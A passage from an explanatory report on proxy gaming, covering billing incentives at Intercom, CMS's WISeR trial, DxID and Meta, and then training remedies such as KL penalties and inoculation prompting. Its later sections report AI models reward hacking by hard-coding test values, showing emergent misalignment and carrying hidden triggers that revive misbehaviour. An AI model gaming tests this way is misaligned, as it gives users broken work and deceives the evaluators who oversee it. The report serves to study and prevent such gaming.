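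Insurers can instead lower their fees for everyone, as Polsky, Dai and the institute's director all expect them to do. This would spare them from judging individual claims, but it would spread the cost unevenly. If one clinic's codes rise by 10 per cent after it buys a scribe and the insurer then cuts all fees by 5 per cent, that clinic still earns 4.5 per cent more than before, while a clinic without a scribe earns 5 per cent less for the same billing. Dai and colleagues expect small practices and clinics that serve poor patients to be among the late adopters. Medicare already makes a similar cut to its payments to Medicare Advantage insurers to offset their more intensive coding.

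A third possibility is for insurers to pay for a diagnosis only when the claim also shows treatment, as the anaemia study might suggest. Dai told Trang he feared clinicians would then provide inappropriate care to justify the higher bill. Transfusions were informative in that study because the hospitals had little to gain from giving them. If insurers required a transfusion as proof of anaemia, hospitals would have a financial reason to give one, and some women might receive blood they did not need.

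## Contracts, court records and incident reports

Claims data record which codes a hospital billed, but not who else earned money from those codes or what they knew about them. Contracts, court filings and internal company documents can supply some of those facts. A price list or contract shows what triggers a payment, but not how anyone responded. A complaint in a lawsuit contains one side's allegations. A signed admission is stronger evidence, because the company has conceded facts that harm it.

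### When a customer gives up

Some vendors of customer-service chatbots charge businesses for each problem the bot solves. Neither the business nor the vendor can directly observe whether a customer's problem is solved, so the charge has to depend on a proxy.

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its bot, Fin, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a page of Intercom's help centre. The company counts a resolution if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Sher confirms that a frustrated customer who just leaves counts as an "assumed resolution", for which Intercom charges.

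Suppose that Fin answers 100 customers. Fifty get what they needed, 30 give up quietly and 20 ask for a person. Intercom bills the business for 80 resolutions, or $79.20, although Fin solved only 50 problems. If the business then made it harder to reach a person, and 10 of the 20 gave up as well, the bill would rise to $89.10 and the reported resolution rate would rise from 80 to 90 per cent, although Fin would still have solved only 50 problems.

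Intercom has several safeguards against wrong charges. It does not charge when Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person, or when Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply. Businesses can also set a hard limit on resolutions and look up every conversation they paid for. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period. But the charge stays if the customer instead telephones the next day or takes their business elsewhere.

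Two of Intercom's billing rules seem to conflict. Sher writes that Intercom does not charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point. But a business can have Fin collect information before handing a customer over. If the customer asks for a person and then stops replying without giving that information, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

How often this kind of error happens is unclear. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, the client bosbeest (2025) reported checking four weeks of tickets. Intercom had marked 16 of the 40 tickets involving Fin as resolved, but bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those 16. By that count, Fin resolved 7 of the 40, or 17.5 per cent (the post gives 12.5), rather than the reported 40 per cent. Nine wrong charges would cost less than $9, and bosbeest's main complaint was that the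 false labels made Intercom's performance reports useless. The count comes from one small client judging its own tickets, so the rate elsewhere could be very different.

At an event that May, Intercom had told clients that it would not charge for a conversation if one of their staff replied after Fin. In the same discussion, the company said this was wrong and that only a request from the customer cancels the charge. The promised rule would have used better evidence in one respect, because staff rarely reply once a problem is solved. But a business could have avoided every charge by having its staff send each customer a short message. bosbeest suspected that Intercom had dropped the rule because it feared such misuse.

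Intercom also charges for sorting sales prospects. The client pays $9.99 if Fin classes a prospect as meeting the client's criteria and passes them on, and $0.99 if it classes the prospect as not meeting them. The court-appointed examiners in Broward County had a similar arrangement. With Fin, the client writes the criteria, and its sales staff will soon notice if Fin keeps sending them poor prospects. There is no evidence that Fin is biased towards the more expensive answer.

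Zendesk, a competitor, introduced rules on 18 May 2026 that require more than a customer's silence. If the customer does not follow up within 72 hours, a language model assesses from the conversation whether the bot satisfactorily resolved the request. Conversations that pass use up part of the resolution allowance in the client's plan, but those that fail or that a human agent had to finish do not. If the model classified 20 of the 30 abandoned conversations in the example above as unresolved, Zendesk would count 60 resolutions where Intercom would count 80.

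The model can judge only what the customer wrote. It should easily recognise a customer who calls the bot useless and leaves. But a customer who accepts a wrong instruction, and discovers the next day that it does not work, may leave the same text as a satisfied one. Zendesk also has a conflict of interest, because it runs the model and earns money from the conversations the model approves. Under its earlier rules, Zendesk gave clients an explanation of each conversation that passed, so they could check the model's reasoning. These published terms establish what each company charges for, but they are not evidence that either has adjusted its bot, or its judge, to raise the bill.

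### A fee for each refusal

On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. In each of six states, a technology company uses AI and clinicians to review services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds and steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient. Otherwise, the company reviews the claim after the treatment but before Medicare pays. Faced with these reviews, a doctor may give up seeking approval or payment.

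The company earns a fee when it refuses and nothing when it approves. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the calculation for a refusal before treatment, which comes to

fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average that Medicare recently paid in that area for an encounter that included the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the proportion of such claims that were denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since Medicare would have saved that money without WISeR. The quality multiplier depends on how the company scores on measures such as accuracy and speed.

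If we use invented figures of $4,000 for the benchmark and 5 per cent for the discount, the adjusted benchmark is $3,800, and a quarter of that is $950.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Fee for one refusal | Refusals needed to earn $950,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $950.00 | 1,000 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $902.50 | 1,053 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $855.00 | 1,112 |

The multiplier alone is a weak deterrent, because a company that fell from the best score to the worst could make up the lost income by refusing about 11 per cent more requests.

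CMS wants to stop care that does not meet Medicare's rules, but the company's fee depends on refusals that nobody overturns. The company loses its fee if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. If the doctor gives up, the company keeps the fee whether or not the patient needed the treatment.

The consultancy Blue & Co. points out that doctors cannot appeal against the refusal of a request for approval, because it is not yet a decision on a claim. They can resubmit the request as often as they like, but to appeal they must first treat the patient without approval, send Medicare a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. No appeal is possible if the patient goes without treatment, because there is no claim.

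The formula also counts the average cost of the refused service as money saved, without subtracting the cost of any other treatment the patient has instead. If a doctor requests the service again after the 120 days and gets approval, the first refusal apparently still earns its fee, even though Medicare then pays for the treatment.

Medicare's usual contractors also review some claims before payment. According to congress.wiki (2026), which reproduces the Congressional Record, CMS pays them for this work based on what the reviews cost. A contractor paid this way earns no more for refusing a claim than for approving it, but it also has less reason to look hard for waste.

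### Medicare's safeguards and the first results

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several protections against wrongful refusals, including review of every refusal by a licensed clinician. Virtix Health, one of the companies, likewise tells doctors that "technology does not issue denials". But the clinicians do these reviews for the company that earns the fee, and they may defer to the software's recommendation.

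CMS also audits the companies' decisions. Besides lowering the quality multiplier, it can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the trial. Removal would cost a company far more than 10 per cent of its fees, so it is probably the stronger deterrent, if the companies believe CMS would use it.

A third safeguard is that a company gets only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request. The company bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, which gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. Under the participant guide, however, a request made 120 days or more after the first refusal counts as a new one, so a second refusal could apparently earn a second fee.

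Finally, CMS takes back the fee if an appeal succeeds. In the payment threshold formula, this is a clawback without a fine. A company that wrongly refuses a request and loses on appeal gives up $950 that it would not have earned by approving, so it is no worse off than if it had approved the request, apart from the cost of the review and the effect on its quality score.

Doctors qualify for exemption from review if they submit at least 10 requests in an assessment period and the company approves at least 90 per cent of them. This protects careful doctors, but it relies on the company's own decisions. A doctor who makes 20 requests can have two refused and still qualify. A third refusal earns the company a fee and keeps that doctor's later requests under review.

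CMS has reason to want some kind of check. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from $509.6 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. Government inspectors had reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. In its Federal Register notice of the trial (2025), CMS argued that earlier prior-authorisation programmes had greatly reduced spending on the services they covered. It also cited evidence that one of them, for ambulance transport, had not harmed quality of care or access. This evidence supports reviewing requests before treatment but does not answer the objection to paying reviewers for refusals.

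Most of the first results come from a critic of the trial, the digital-rights group EFF (2026), which sued for CMS's records and obtained about 1,000 pages. The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan. Reviewers were supposed to respond within 72 hours, but many responded late, and one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio reported that patients waited in pain.

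Those figures are consistent with a company refusing requests to earn more money, but they do not prove that it did. Some of the requests may have been for unnecessary care, and others may have lacked the right documents. The count also comes from a status report of 30 March, when doctors still had months to overturn refusals by resubmitting. Delays may have had more to do with the rushed launch than with the fee. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready, even though its contract paid nothing for approvals.

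A better test would be to ask clinicians with no share in the savings to review a sample of refusals, and count how many they uphold. The amount of money at stake may change. KFF expects the trial to have a modest effect in its first year, partly because CMS separately cut the price of skin substitutes. CMS expects that cut to reduce spending on them by nearly 90 per cent. KFF says CMS could also extend the trial to more services and states.

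### Paid to find more diagnoses

DxID, a company in New York, earned money by finding reasons for Medicare to pay more, whereas WISeR's reviewers earn it by finding reasons not to pay. DxID's clients were Medicare Advantage insurers, whose income rises with the diagnoses on record. According to the Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2021), DxID searched patients' records for diagnoses that doctors and earlier coders had supposedly missed, and received up to 20 per cent of the extra revenue.

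The government multiplies a base payment by each member's risk score. In the complaint's example, diabetes without complications adds 0.118 to the score, while diabetes with acute complications adds 0.368. If the base payment is $1,000 a month (an invented figure), changing the first code to the second adds $250 a month, or $3,000 a year, to the insurer's revenue. A 20 per cent fee on that is $600. A reviewer who deleted the more serious code because it was wrong would reduce that revenue and so earn no fee.

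A diagnosis counts for payment only if a doctor documented it during a visit that year and it affected the patient's care. The Justice Department alleged that DxID disregarded this rule, in part by going back through charts that others had already reviewed, often several times, and coding conditions that the charts merely mentioned or that a computer algorithm had suggested.

DxID, a subsidiary of the insurer Independent Health, sent doctors forms inviting them to add diagnoses to a patient's record up to a year after the visit. Some of these diagnoses came from old problem lists or laboratory results. Others, according to the complaint, were conditions that DxID's algorithm only predicted the patient should have. DxID's founder, Betsy Gaffney, allegedly wanted most of the forms to include chronic kidney disease, because "[p]retty much everyone over age 70 has some level" of it. The government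 said that DxID and Independent Health submitted more than 125,000 diagnosis codes from these late additions.

Gaffney's alleged reasoning shows why even an accurate prediction is a poor basis for a bill. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40 per cent of patients over 70 have kidney disease. An algorithm could predict that rate perfectly across 1,000 such patients, but an insurer that billed for all 1,000 would bill wrongly for 600 of them. A doctor's signature was supposed to distinguish patients who had a disease from those who did not, but the government alleged that doctors often signed without any basis.

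Group Health Cooperative, an insurer in Washington State and a DxID client, used the chart searches but refused to take part in the late additions. Teresa Ross, who worked on this kind of payment at Group Health, filed the original whistleblower suit in 2012. The False Claims Act does not require the government to prove intent to defraud. It also covers people who act in reckless disregard of the truth or deliberately avoid learning it, so a company cannot protect itself by never checking its algorithm's output.

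No court decided whether the allegations were true. Group Health Cooperative settled in November 2020, and in December 2024 the Justice Department announced that Independent Health would pay up to $98 million and Gaffney $2 million to settle the rest of the case. The fee gave DxID a clear motive, and the government described in detail a method consistent with that motive. But defendants may also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and the government did not say in its complaint how many of the 125,000 codes described conditions that patients had.

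### A drug maker pays for an alert

Practice Fusion, which sold medical-records software, admitted much more. Its software showed doctors alerts about possible treatment while they were seeing patients. According to the Department of Justice's 2020 press release *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. Both companies expected the alert to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for it and helped design it.

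The drug maker paid the software company, Practice Fusion, outside any rule of the health system, so this was a side payment in the strict game-theoretic sense. It paid once, in advance, so Practice Fusion did not earn more each time a doctor prescribed the drug. Practice Fusion's income from future deals would still have depended on results, and it promoted the alert to the drug maker by promising a good return on the investment.

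The Justice Department's account does not indicate that the alert used machine learning, and it may have used a simple list of criteria. The case is still relevant to classifiers because an outsider might pay to change the settings of any system that decides which patients trigger a message. A doctor who sees only the message cannot tell whether those settings came from a medical guideline or a marketing department.

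The company admitted soliciting and receiving the kickback for the opioid alert, in an agreement that let it avoid trial if it met certain conditions. It agreed to pay just over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture. Separate civil settlements of about $118.6 million covered further allegations that it did not admit, including that drug companies had paid for 13 other alerts. According to the press release, doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing the sponsored alerts, but some would have prescribed the same drugs anyway, and the release includes no estimate of how many.

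Another of the civil allegations is closer to ordinary specification gaming. The government paid doctors to use certified record-keeping software. To be certified, the software had to let users export a set of summaries for all their patients. Practice Fusion allegedly told the certifying body that its software could do this when several versions could not. After getting the certificate, the company allegedly switched the feature off altogether and made users ask for their data. Certification was a proxy for useful software, and doctors continued to collect payments that depended on certification.

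### Suspected scammers pay more

A company can also profit when a classifier's score is too low to trigger a ban. On 6 November 2025, Reuters described internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). The documents showed that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95 per cent probability that they were committing fraud. If the estimate was lower but still high enough to raise suspicion, Meta charged them more to win its advertising auctions.

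A high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans. But if Meta could only ban an advertiser or leave it alone, a 95 per cent threshold would make sense only if banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. If the system accurately gave each of 100 advertisers a 90 per cent probability of fraud, Meta would keep all 100, including 90 frauds.

The higher price, which Meta called a penalty bid, should drive some fraudulent advertisers away, but Meta earns more from each advertisement that remains. In an invented example, 100 suspect advertisements cost $10 each and the penalty raises the price to $15. Meta's revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,050 if 70 remain, and falls to $900 if 60 do. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the aim was to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests had found fewer reports of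 scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, the higher price did not make up for the lost advertisements, though it would still have cost Meta less than a ban.

Other documents suggest that revenue influenced how strictly Meta enforced its rules. Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Stone said that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

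The most widely quoted figure is Meta's projection that 10.1 per cent of its revenue for 2024, or about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The figure includes illegal gambling and prohibited medical products, so it is not an estimate of scams alone. A separate document put annual revenue from the "higher risk" scam advertisements at about $7 billion. Stone called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected one. He also said that the documents gave a selective view of Meta's work, and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

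Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, and a November 2024 document said that revenue from the riskiest scam advertisements almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. Under the payment threshold formula, a penalty that small gives an owner little reason to lower the threshold for a ban. The same document said that Meta's leadership had decided to act only when regulation was impending. Stone denied that this was company policy.

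Taiwan required Meta to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatened a larger penalty, $180,000 for each scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. But its systems then showed the blocked advertisements more often to people in other countries, and Meta acknowledged in a March 2025 document that the harm would move there too.

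The public has Reuters' account of these documents and Meta's replies, but no court has tested either. A later lawsuit, BLB&G's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), draws partly on the Reuters reporting, so it is not fully independent support. The documents are good evidence that Meta knew it earned money from advertisers it suspected and weighed that money when deciding how to treat them. They do not show that anyone chose the 95 per cent threshold to keep the revenue.

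### Cleaning up a regulator's test

Meta also had reason to improve a number that regulators looked at. In 2024 it feared that Japan would require it to verify all advertisers. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 per cent. Its staff realised that Japanese regulators were judging its progress by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements.

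According to a second Reuters article, from 31 December 2025, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scams in the library. They then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Within months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days. A Japanese politician said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the requirement. Meta later used the method in other countries.

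Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He said that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams on the platforms. Both accounts can be true. In an invented example, there are 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' searches would find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 protects some users, but it reduces the total by only 5 per cent while the search results fall to zero. The searches had been a reasonable sample as long as Meta did not know which words the regulators typed.

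## Remedies that have been tested

Meta would have found it harder to clean up the results of the Japanese regulators' test if the searches had been less predictable. Other remedies keep the same measure but limit how hard anyone optimises it, or change who earns money from it. Limits on optimisation have been tested in the most experiments.

### Stopping before the goal falls

If the true result rises during training and then falls, a developer should stop at the peak, but it is hard to find the peak without measuring the true result. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that requires only the proxy and a limit on how wrong the proxy could be.

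One analysis treats a reward as a direction. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often the system takes each action in each situation, and a policy earns more the further it lies in the reward's direction. The angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree. Training first moves the policy straight towards higher proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, such as an action it already takes every time. It can then raise the proxy reward only by moving along that limit in a new direction, which may lower the true reward.

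Suppose the developer believes that the proxy is at most 30 degrees from the goal. If training now moves at 50 degrees to the proxy, it is at most 80 degrees from the goal, so the true reward is still rising. At 65 degrees to the proxy, it could be 95 degrees from the goal, and the true reward could be falling. The developer should therefore stop when the angle to the proxy passes 60 degrees. The proxy alone reveals this moment, because it then rises at less than half of its fastest possible rate. For a maximum angle of θ, training stops when

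proxy gain per unit of change in the policy < sin θ × fastest possible gain

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 trials without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used. Because the rule is designed for the worst possible true goal, it often stopped training while the true reward was still rising. The average loss was between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The rule had no benefit in the roughly four-fifths of trials where the true reward would not have fallen without it.

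The researchers could calculate the angle between the two rewards because they had built both, but a developer has to estimate it, perhaps by asking experts to judge a sample of results. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the rule can in the worst case allow as much damage as having no rule. The rule also requires knowing how often the system visits each situation, which is hard to estimate for a large system.

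### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

Developers of language models commonly use a penalty instead, so that training maximises

scorer's reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how surprising the trained model's answers would be to someone who expected the starting model's. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is to give an answer than the starting model is, averaged over the trained model's answers. If the starting model flatters the user in 10 per cent of answers, the trained model does so in 50 per cent, and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.5 × log 5 + 0.5 × log(5/9), or about 0.51. A larger β increases the penalty for any such change.

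Because the penalty is an average, a model can avoid most of it by changing very few answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this defeats the penalty if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. In the table, a scoring error gives one worthless answer a huge reward, and every other answer gets zero. (The figures are invented.)

| Reward for the worthless answer | How often the starting model gives it | How often the trained model gives it | Average reward | KL divergence |
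|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0017 |

The average reward is the same in every row, but the penalty shrinks towards zero. At least 99 per cent of the answers are as good as before, so the model has gained reward without becoming more useful. This strategy fails when errors are normally distributed. Making an error of 100 standard deviations appear once in 100 answers would then produce a divergence of about 50, because the starting model would almost never make one.

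The proof shows that these bad policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no ceiling, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

The researchers examined two public reward models to find out which case is more realistic. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token strings with extreme rewards. If a model produced the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. A model could gain far more reward in ordinary ways for the same divergence penalty. This is good evidence about the two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

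The penalty can fail even when the proxy's errors have light tails. The gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the proxy's errors depended on the quality of the answer. They describe a scorer that is exact on the best answers but makes normally distributed (light-tailed) errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers.

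A cap on the reward rules out the extreme strategy in the table. Researchers who train systems to play Atari video games limit each reward to between −1 and 1. But a cap can do harm where extreme results matter. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

*Correlated Proxies* proposes a penalty that, unlike the usual one, compares the situations that the old and new policies reach as well as their actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy score fell as insulin use rose, and one policy learned to give slightly less insulin. Each dose looked ordinary, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual glucose levels would have been large, even though a penalty on unusual doses would have been very small.

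The second change is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the likelihood ratio minus 1 rather than the ratio's logarithm. An answer that has become 10,000 times more likely counts as 9.2 in the KL average and 9,999 in the chi-squared average. In the three rows of the table above, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so it grows as the rare answer becomes more extreme.

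The new penalty also comes with a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × chi-squared divergence)] / *r*

If the correlation is 0.8 and the divergence is 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but at a divergence of 4 the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain. A developer who can estimate the correlation can therefore check during training whether the true reward must have improved.

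The researchers tried the penalty on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
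| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the one it started from. In the traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, the automated cars learned to block the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely.

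The chi-squared penalty beat the usual KL penalty on all five tasks, but not always by much. For the chatbot, the difference of 0.13 was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic task, the chi-squared penalty achieved only about a ninth of the possible improvement, and a KL penalty on situations alone did slightly better, at −10.24.

These results also overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice. For each one, the table shows the strength that gave the best true reward, but a developer usually cannot observe the true reward. The chi-squared penalty seemed to work over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess would do less harm. It is harder to implement, because the developer has to train a second network to estimate how unfamiliar the situations are.

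### Combining scorers and holding one back

A developer can also improve the proxy while still optimizing against it just as hard. One way is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose three models score a confident but mediocre answer 8, 5 and 5, and a better answer 6, 6 and 6. Using only the first model would reward the worse answer. Averaging the scores gives both answers 6, which removes the false advantage but doesn't rank the better answer first. Taking the lowest score gives 5 and 6, which ranks them correctly.

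Combining scores helps only with errors that the models do not share. If all three learned from the same raters to score a confident tone highly, they might all give the first answer 8. Taking the lowest score also penalises a good answer that any one of the models underrates. Retraining the reward models on new answers may not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots.

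Another approach is to keep one measure out of training. If the training score rises while this held-out measure stays flat, the gains are probably false. Gao and colleagues used their gold judge this way, and hidden tests serve the same purpose for programs.

A held-out measure becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between versions of a model, because choosing is also a form of optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* illustrates the risk with a chatbot experiment that used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The researchers did not report a run trained on this larger model because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. Any detector of gaming also becomes a proxy once a developer uses its output as a training signal.

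### Hiding, varying and delaying the measure

The advice in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) is for organisations that measure people, but much of it would apply to a classifier that decides payments. Manheim discusses four design options for making gaming harder but does not test them.

Secrecy works because people cannot game a measure they do not know. But it tends to fade, since people can see who gets rewarded and infer the rule, and managers whose own results depend on the measure have a reason to leak it. Two earlier experiments support secrecy. Hiding the formula reduced errors in Kenya, and hiding the tests reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench.

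Under randomisation, people know the possible measures but not which one will count. Suppose an insurer lists five features of a visit note and draws one at random after the claim arrives. Padding one feature costs a doctor $12 and brings in $40 if that feature counts. If it always counted, the doctor would gain $28. If it counts one time in five, padding brings in $8 on average, which is less than it costs. But an honest note that is weak on one feature now loses $40 one time in five, which doctors may reasonably find unfair. The method also fails if software can pad all five features for less than $40.

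Diversification means measuring more things. Manheim points out that a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic is not judged on science or art at all. Even a crude measure of those subjects would give it a reason to keep teaching them. The new measures need different weaknesses from the old ones, though, because testing more subjects does not stop pupils from cheating on tests. People may also stop responding to a combination of measures that is too complicated to understand.

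With later specification, the payer decides part of the measure after the work is finished. It might announce ten possible measures, then discard any that people seem to have gamed. This delays feedback and invites favouritism. An insurer could also pick whichever weights cost it least, which is a reason to follow Manheim's suggestion that an outside party choose.

He also suggests paying people for reaching a standard instead of for every extra point. This removes the reward for extreme scores, but people may then aim at the standard itself, as the clinic did with its threshold. Manheim gives the similar example of airlines treating a legal limit on crews' working hours as a target.

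### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

A model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour in training sometimes behaves badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this spread without fixing the flawed score. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the shortcut the score rewards, then removes the instruction when people use the model.

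Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small language model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that cheated by returning the one value a visible test expected instead of solving the problem. In the inoculated version, every training request also asked for code that worked only on that test. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when asked to, so it should still write ordinary code when nobody asks it to cheat. A model trained without the instruction would learn to cheat on ordinary requests.

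The researchers then gave the models new problems without the instruction. They counted a solution as reward hacking if it passed the visible test but failed either of two hidden ones. Inoculation reduced hacking and increased correct solutions. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before training, although every example it learned from cheated. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in the programming language C#, worked much less well, so the change of prompt between training and use does not alone explain the result.

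The method can be sensitive to wording. In a test on sycophancy, replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct" removed much of the benefit. Instructions that provoked the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. This way of choosing instructions failed for Qwen, because none of them made the model cheat before training.

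Wichers and colleagues trained their models to imitate fixed answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a model finds its own shortcuts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation in reinforcement learning in 2025 and reduced emergent misalignment, meaning misbehaviour beyond the hacking itself, by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic has since begun to use inoculation in training Claude. During training, the instruction permits the hack and the scorer still rewards it, so the model has no reason to stop hacking, and a developer who wants working programs still has to fix the tests.

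Anthropic also measured misbehaviour without the training instruction in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested prompts that resemble the training. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. With that instruction present, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6 per cent of unrelated questions if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. Prompts similar or opposite in meaning to the instruction did not cause misaligned answers in the model trained on its own answers.

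GPT-4.1 models trained on facts about Hitler gave their name as Hitler in 31 per cent of replies to a prompt in the training format. After inoculation, most did so rarely or never, but adding the inoculation instruction to the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the behaviour back.

Two more familiar remedies had the same weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmless conversations into the insecure code used to train GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. The rate was 25 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. When they trained the model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate with the template fell to 0.41 per cent. A safety test without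 the template would have found almost nothing wrong in either model.

These experiments used small-scale imitation training, so they do not show how often such triggers exist in Claude. They give some reason to expect weaker triggers there, because Anthropic's training had two features that helped other models. Training on a model's own answers helped GPT-4.1, and including written reasoning reduced the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent.

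### Separating the scorer from whoever gains

Inoculation changes what a model learns from a flawed score. A payer can try something similar with people by keeping the score but changing who profits when it is wrong. An independent audit makes a false label more likely to be found, a clawback recovers the money, and a new billing unit changes what the payer pays for.

Existing data on audits cover only detection. The Blue Cross audit of anaemia codes found unsupported diagnoses, and Velasco and colleagues' token audit detected simulated overcharging, but neither shows that hospitals or software companies bill more honestly when they expect an audit. An audit is independent only if someone other than the party that benefits chooses and pays the auditor.

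Clawbacks have recovered money, as in the settlements over DxID's diagnosis codes, but this does not show how the company bills afterwards. Repayment alone, as in WISeR's clawback, is a weak deterrent. Meta decided to verify advertisers in Taiwan when it faced large fines, which is the best sign that larger penalties change behaviour, although some of the harm moved to other countries.

The evidence on changing the billing unit varies by product. Charging for language models by the character is still a proposal, supported by a proof and simulated revenues. Zendesk's rules for counting a resolution require more than the customer's silence, but its published terms do not show whether this makes the charges more accurate. In the United States, the share of office visits billed at high levels kept rising after new coding rules took effect in 2021, though it might have risen faster under the old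 rules.

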